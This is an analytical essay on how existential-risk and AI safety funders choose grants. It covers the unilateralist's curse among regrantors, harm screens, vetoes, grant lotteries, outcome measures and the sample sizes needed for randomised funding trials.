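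Conflicts of interest arise among experts too. Bengio sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board, and the project awarded a grant to LawZero, which he founded. Nothing suggests that he influenced the award, and a board without leading researchers would know less about the subject. But the institute didn't explain in its announcement how it handled the overlap. The effective-altruist funders faced criticism for similar ties, and a public programme in the same small field can't avoid them entirely.

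The host university can matter more than any funder. The Future of Humanity Institute had several public and private funders, so it looked fairly safe if one of them refused to support it. Yet the Oxford faculty that housed it froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020, decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and closed it in April 2024, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Council grants usually go through universities, so moving from private to public money can give a researcher one more body that can refuse.

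### Replacing private money or adding to it

Suppose a private funder would support a certain good project with a probability of 50 percent, and a council would do so with a probability of 20 percent. If the council replaces the private funder, the project's chance falls from 50 to 20 percent. If it works alongside the private funder and the two decide independently, the chance rises to 60 percent, because the project fails only when both refuse:

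1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6

The gain is relatively larger for work that private funders dislike. A project with a 5 percent chance of private money would have a 24 percent chance with the council added, nearly five times as much. These gains depend on the council judging projects independently. If its reviewers approve only projects that the private funder would also fund, adding the council changes nothing. Joint calls and shared advisers make such overlap more likely.

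A second funder also gives a dangerous project another chance of being funded. Suppose each funder had a 10 percent chance of overlooking an experiment's dangers and paying for it. With two independent funders, the chance that at least one would pay for it is 19 percent. Councils' ethics and safety checks reduce this risk, but one funder's check doesn't help if the researcher can get the money from another funder that doesn't check.

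Public funding that starts as an addition to private donations can also replace them over time, because private donors look for neglected work and may leave a field when public money arrives. This would be sensible if the council paid for the same things. In biosecurity, for example, a donor gains little by adding a few million dollars to a billion-pound preparedness budget. But if donors also stopped supporting advocacy and new organisations because the total looked large, that work would lose its only funders. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without its grant, which guards against the opposite problem of public money going to work that private donors would have funded.

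Public grants and private donations can serve different purposes within one institution. In 2017 the Future of Humanity Institute's academic grants arrived in large, unpredictable amounts. Open Philanthropy argued that a reserve of unrestricted money would let the institute offer someone a job without waiting to hear about a grant, and keep staff on when one grant ended before the next began. At Cambridge, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used private support to fund a five-year post for its director. According to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* grant page, the centre could not have recruited a director without it. This is the donor's own account, but it is credible because councils mostly fund projects, and a centre still needs someone to run it between projects.

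## Does the evidence carry over to existential-risk work?

Most measurements of how well funders choose come from public research councils. These councils make hundreds of grants a year, and a bad grant usually only wastes money. Existential-risk funders make fewer grants, can't tell whether they have prevented a catastrophe, and sometimes receive proposals that could make one more likely.

### One yes can be enough to do harm

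Suppose a researcher wants money to publish a review of how viruses become more transmissible. The review could help people design vaccines or build a weapon. If 19 regrantors refuse because of the danger and the twentieth pays, the review comes out anyway.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain why this happens even among people who all want the best for the world. In their model, each person estimates a project's value with some random error and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. If the project is in fact harmful, and each of N people has an independent probability p of wrongly thinking it good, then

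chance that somebody goes ahead = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If 20 regrantors each have an independent 5 percent chance of mistakenly funding a project, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. A single grantmaker with the same judgement would fund it 5 percent of the time. The most optimistic regrantor determines whether the project is funded, and that person's judgement is likely to be further off in a larger group.

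The 5 percent is an assumption and may be too low. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, people's errors are typically as large as the harm itself, so each person has a 16 percent chance of approving. With four people, the chance that at least one approves is about 50 percent.

Regrantors don't all study every proposal, and if only five of the 20 look at this one, the chance falls to 23 percent. But an applicant can take a rejected proposal to another regrantor or another fund, so more people could approve it than are on any one programme's list. A donor lottery has less of this problem because only one winner at a time can make the mistake.

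### Second opinions, screens and vetoes

The obvious remedy is to require two regrantors to approve. The chance that at least two of the 20 make the same mistake is

1 − 0.95²⁰ − 20 × 0.05 × 0.95¹⁹ ≈ 26 percent

The rule also stops good projects that few people appreciate. The last column below shows what happens to a valuable but odd project that each regrantor has a 10 percent chance of liking.

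| Rule for 20 regrantors | Harmful project gets money | Odd but good project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| One approval | 64% | 88% |
| Two approvals | 26% | 61% |
| Three approvals | 8% | 32% |
| Majority | almost never | almost never |
| One regrantor, picked at random, decides | 5% | 10% |
| One approval plus a separate check for harm | 13% | 79% |

The last row assumes that the check catches four harmful projects in five and wrongly stops one good project in ten. If so, it does better than a second approval in both columns, because the checkers only have to judge whether a project is dangerous, not whether they like it. The Future Fund and Manifund both combined regrantors with such a central check, but nobody has measured how many harmful projects these checks catch.

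Checkers also need to know the subject. EA Funds has launched a Transformative AI Fund that will support biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI, partly because the fund has little expertise in those fields. This is prudent, but it leaves people who work on pandemics or nuclear war with one fewer place to apply.

Giving every regrantor a veto would create the opposite problem. If each of 20 people has a 5 percent chance of wrongly thinking a good project harmful, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of them will block it. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and give the vetoes of the UN Security Council's permanent members as an example.

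A temporary hold would be safer than a veto. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss the dangers. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and set guidelines. A funder could likewise let any regrantor delay a grant for two weeks while outside experts review it.

Averaging scores also gives weight to one person's serious concern without giving that person a veto. The Long-Term Future Fund had its managers score applications from −5 to +5 and approved those whose average passed a threshold, which was 2.9 in the second half of 2023. An application with scores of 5, 4 and −3 would average 2 and fail, while one with 5, 4 and 0 would average 3 and pass. A rule that only counted approvals would treat the two the same. The fund also said it would refuse projects it expected to do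 net harm, however much money it had.

All the percentages in the table assume that people make mistakes independently. If every regrantor has the same blind spot, all of them will be fooled by the same projects. The chance that a harmful project gets money is then only 5 percent, but requiring a second approval doesn't lower it. Real regrantors fall somewhere between these two cases. Some of Timaeus's regrantors relied on another's endorsement, so two approvals could have reflected mostly one person's judgement. A second opinion is more useful if the second person forms it before learning who gave the first.

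Nearly every application to the Survival and Flourishing Fund needs a speculation grant before the main round, so applicants in effect need two approvals. *Lightcone Commons*, the announcement of a new programme that uses the same S-process, describes a plan to drop that requirement. This would make it easier for newcomers to be considered, but a dangerous project would have to get past one fewer person to be funded.

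### Would more caution make funding worse?

Bostrom and colleagues admit that the historical record seems to favour people who acted alone. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that earlier societies may have put so much pressure on people to conform that the curse merely offset it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* makes their admission central to its reply.

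If critics of existential-risk funders are right, the field already has too much pressure to conform, at least for unfamiliar ideas. Requiring two approvals for every grant would add to it. It makes more sense to save second approvals and expert checks for work that could plausibly cause great harm, such as research on dangerous pathogens, and to let one enthusiast pay for a book or a course.

It isn't always clear which projects belong in which group. Testing AI systems may help companies make those systems more capable, as Richardson feared. Some people would call a campaign against AI companies harmful because it might embarrass the rest of the field. Reviewers who are asked to screen out harmful projects can easily end up screening out unpopular ones. One safeguard is to require anyone who objects to explain, at least to other reviewers, how the project would cause harm.

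Regrantors who can't consult anyone can still protect themselves by assuming that everyone else has said no. In another of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, projects' true values and people's errors in estimating them both have a standard deviation of 1. Two people do best if each acts only when they estimate a project's value at more than 0.54, and four people do best with a threshold of 1. This policy would make Manifund's regrantors more cautious about projects that others have examined and declined, but not about those that nobody else has seen.

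### Are there enough good proposals for a draw?

A threshold lottery is pointless if the funder can afford every proposal above the threshold, as happened twice in New Zealand. Existential-risk funders reject most applicants, but that alone doesn't show that they have more good proposals than they can fund.

The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate fell quickly. From January 2022 to April 2023 it accepted 37 percent of applications, or half of those it didn't reject at first glance (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, *April 2023*, 2023). Over the next 11 months it accepted 19 percent, or 24 percent excluding quick rejections (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, *May 2023 to March 2024*, 2024). The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers (2026), a group of funders, supported a much smaller share in its first open call, 12 of nearly 500 applications. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025)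 describes a blog's grant programme for many kinds of projects, including some outside existential risk.

| Round | Grants | Share of applications |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | 37% |
| Long-Term Future Fund, May 2023 to March 2024 | 159 | 19% |
| Alignment Project, first round | 60 | 7% |
| ACX Grants, 2025 | 42 | 6% |
| Future Fund open call, 2022 | 69 | 4% |
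| Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers, first call | 12 | 2% |

The number of fundable proposals that got nothing is the most useful figure for judging whether a lottery would work, but funders rarely publish it. The Long-Term Future Fund came close to doing so in 2023, when it was unsure of its income and put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had passed its bar. If it had instead held a lottery among all the applicants above the bar, each would have had about a 60 percent chance of funding, close to the 65 percent in New Zealand.

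The surplus depends on how much money is available. Before November 2022 the fund's bar was only 2.0, and the fund never found enough applications above it to spend $7.5 million in six months. EA Funds now expects a lot of new money from people who got rich through AI, and thinks there will be too few organisations to use it. If that is right, AI safety funders may soon have no reason to hold a threshold lottery. Nuclear funders are in a different position. If even one in ten of the consortium's applications was fundable, about 50 good proposals were competing for 12 grants.

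Astral Codex Ten turned down some good ideas for lack of money, and others because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough to feel comfortable funding them. A draw would help only with the first group, because a funder that doesn't understand a project can't tell whether it is harmless, and so shouldn't put it in a draw.

A tie-break lottery needs only two proposals that the funder can't rank. The Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary* gives nine lightly fictionalised examples of applications close to the funding threshold, costing from $6,000 to $175,000. They include standards for screening DNA orders, a book on the law of catastrophic risk and three years of doctoral research on how predictable AI systems are. One commenter asked whether some of them would have met the threshold with a smaller budget, which is worth trying before drawing lots.

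With so few proposals, a lottery could leave a whole field without a grant. Two of the nine proposals were about biosecurity. If the fund drew four winners from the nine, both would lose 28 percent of the time. Funders can prevent this by drawing separately for each field, provided each field has enough proposals.

### What would count as success?

A health funder can eventually count how many patients a new treatment saved. But an experimenter would need about 148,000 Earths with existential-risk grants and another 148,000 without them to detect a fall in the chance of a global catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.9 percent by the usual statistical standards. Researchers who study these grants therefore have to measure something other than the change in risk.

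Publications are easy to count and suit a university project on how neural networks work. They are a poor measure of what someone achieved by using a grant to change careers or negotiate a safety standard, and in biosecurity the responsible decision may be not to publish. Public records are also incomplete. In the period that Bergal and colleagues covered, 52 grantees asked the Long-Term Future Fund not to report on their grants publicly, about one for every six grants it paid.

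It's also easy to check whether an organisation still exists, but survival partly reflects its leaders' skill at raising money, and a dangerous organisation can thrive. A group that finishes its work and closes would count as a failure. Using follow-up funding as a measure has the same weakness, and it also favours whatever large funders like.

Experts who rate projects a few years after the grant can assess confidential work and mark down projects that did harm. But they may share the outlook of the people who chose the grants, and knowing who won may affect their opinions. They should therefore not see who funded a project, as far as that is possible in a field where people know each other. One rating per project isn't enough, and averaging three would make the result much more reliable, as it did in Erosheva and colleagues' study of NIH reviewers.

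The most informative measure is probably whether anyone other than the field's funders changed what they do. For example, a company might adopt a screening rule for DNA orders, or a government might add a plan for feeding people after a nuclear war to its emergency manual. Such changes are closer to reducing risk than citations are, though they can take many years, and a rule that companies adopt may turn out to be useless.

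Stafford (2025), in *ARMA Research Evaluation SIG Drop-In Session*, describes work on a standard set of measures for trials of research funding. The list so far includes the quality and novelty of projects, the number and diversity of applications, how much effort applicants and reviewers put in, and what applicants think. Existential-risk funders could use the same measures to compare their results with those of research councils, but would have to add one for harm.

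If a draw decides who gets the money, even flawed measures allow a fair comparison, as long as their flaws affect winners and losers equally.

### How many grants would a trial need?

Suppose one way of choosing grants succeeds 20 percent of the time and another succeeds 30 percent of the time. The number of grants needed in each arm of a trial is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

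where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance (the trial's "power") of detecting one that does. With 20 and 30 percent, n = 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290.

| Success rates to tell apart | Grants in each arm |
|---|---|
| 20% and 40% | 80 |
| 20% and 30% | 290 |
| 20% and 25% | 1,090 |
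| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |

A trial with two arms of 290 grants each would need 580 grants. The Long-Term Future Fund made just over 820 in its whole existence, according to EA Funds, and Manifund's regrantors have made 331. The nuclear consortium, at 12 grants a round, would need about 48 rounds. A smaller trial would probably produce very wide uncertainty intervals, as New Zealand's study of 88 researchers did.

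The last row of the table is the most discouraging for hits-based giving. If nearly all the benefit comes from one grant in a hundred, a method that doubles the number of such grants is twice as good, but no existential-risk funder could detect the improvement by counting hits.

Ordinary science funders also struggle to get large enough samples. In *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023) worked through a hypothetical trial at a large British health programme. It would assign borderline proposals at random to either a lottery or the usual committee and compare the benefit to patients. Detecting a moderate difference of 0.4 standard deviations with 90 percent power would require 132 funded projects in each arm, or 1,320 applications at a 20 percent success rate. The programme's panels would supply about 180 applications a year, so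 allocating the grants would take 7.3 years. The research would need about ten more years to reach patients, so the results would be available in about year 17.

AI is changing so fast that AI safety funders can hardly wait 17 years. Stafford and colleagues suggest recruiting several funders and measuring outcomes that appear early. One of the paper's reviewers, Merle Jacob, doubted that results from a trial across several funders would apply to many real situations, and called such trials "a solution in search of a problem." That is too harsh as a general verdict, but a funder needs to decide what it wants to learn before drawing lots.

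A funder could test whether a committee chooses better than chance by using a design that the blogger deevybee (2018) suggested for the Wellcome Trust's seed funding. The funder would randomly assign applicants to two streams. A committee would choose the winners in one, and a lottery would choose among good enough proposals in the other. This design addresses the right question, but both streams need to be large.

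### A test that a fund could run

Drawing lots only among borderline applications answers a more modest question, which is whether those grants make any difference. A fund could do it like this:

1. Before the round, publish the main outcome, the date for measuring it and the method of analysis. Ask all applicants to agree to a follow-up whether they win or lose.
2. Have people who know each field remove any proposal that could plausibly do serious harm.
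3. Score the rest as usual. Fund the clear winners, reject the clear losers, and set aside those whose scores are too close to the bar to separate.
4. Draw half of these at random, separately for each field and for small and large grants.
5. After one year, ask winners and losers what they did and who paid for it. Offer them a small fee so that losers have a reason to reply.
6. After three years, have three outside experts rate each person's work without knowing who won.

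Applicants who lose the lottery but find money elsewhere should stay in the losing group when the fund compares results. Excluding them would remove the most promising people from that group and make the grants look better than they were. Their success also shows how often another funder would have stepped in.

Answering the one-year question takes few people. If 80 percent of winners and 30 percent of losers carry out their projects, the formula gives about a dozen people in each group, though 40 or 50 would be much safer. With 45 in each, the fund could say with reasonable confidence that its money raised the share of projects that went ahead by between 32 and 68 percentage points. That would be better evidence of counterfactual impact than any regranting programme has published. It wouldn't show that the projects were worth doing, and judging that with any precision from the three-year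 ratings would take far more people.

The Long-Term Future Fund received 825 applications in the 11 months that Zhang and colleagues covered. If a tenth were borderline, a lottery among a year's borderline applications would have had about 45 winners and 45 losers. At the fund's earlier average of $34,600 a grant, the winners would have cost around $1.6 million, but the fund would have spent that money on similar projects anyway. Paying three experts $100 an hour to spend two hours each on each of the 90 projects would add $54,000.

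That fund no longer exists. The Long-Term Future Fund's *Closing the LTFF* explains that its managers wanted to do other work and that most of its pending applications have moved to Lightcone Commons, which expects to give $15–25 million in its first round. The Transformative AI Fund is starting with about $1 million, enough for fewer than 30 grants of the old average size. Because it accepts applications at any time, it would have to toss a coin for each borderline case or hold a monthly draw. Several funders would probably need to pool their results.

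Anyone with access to the old fund's records could learn something sooner. The funding bar rose from 2.5 to 2.9 in July 2023 because money was short, so an application that averaged 2.7 would have been funded in June but not in August. Comparing what became of applications with such scores before and after the change would be a natural experiment, in which events rather than researchers decide who gets the money. AI safety changed a lot in those months, which could also explain some of the difference. A bigger worry is that managers scored most carefully near the current bar, so a 2.7 may not have meant the same thing after the bar moved.
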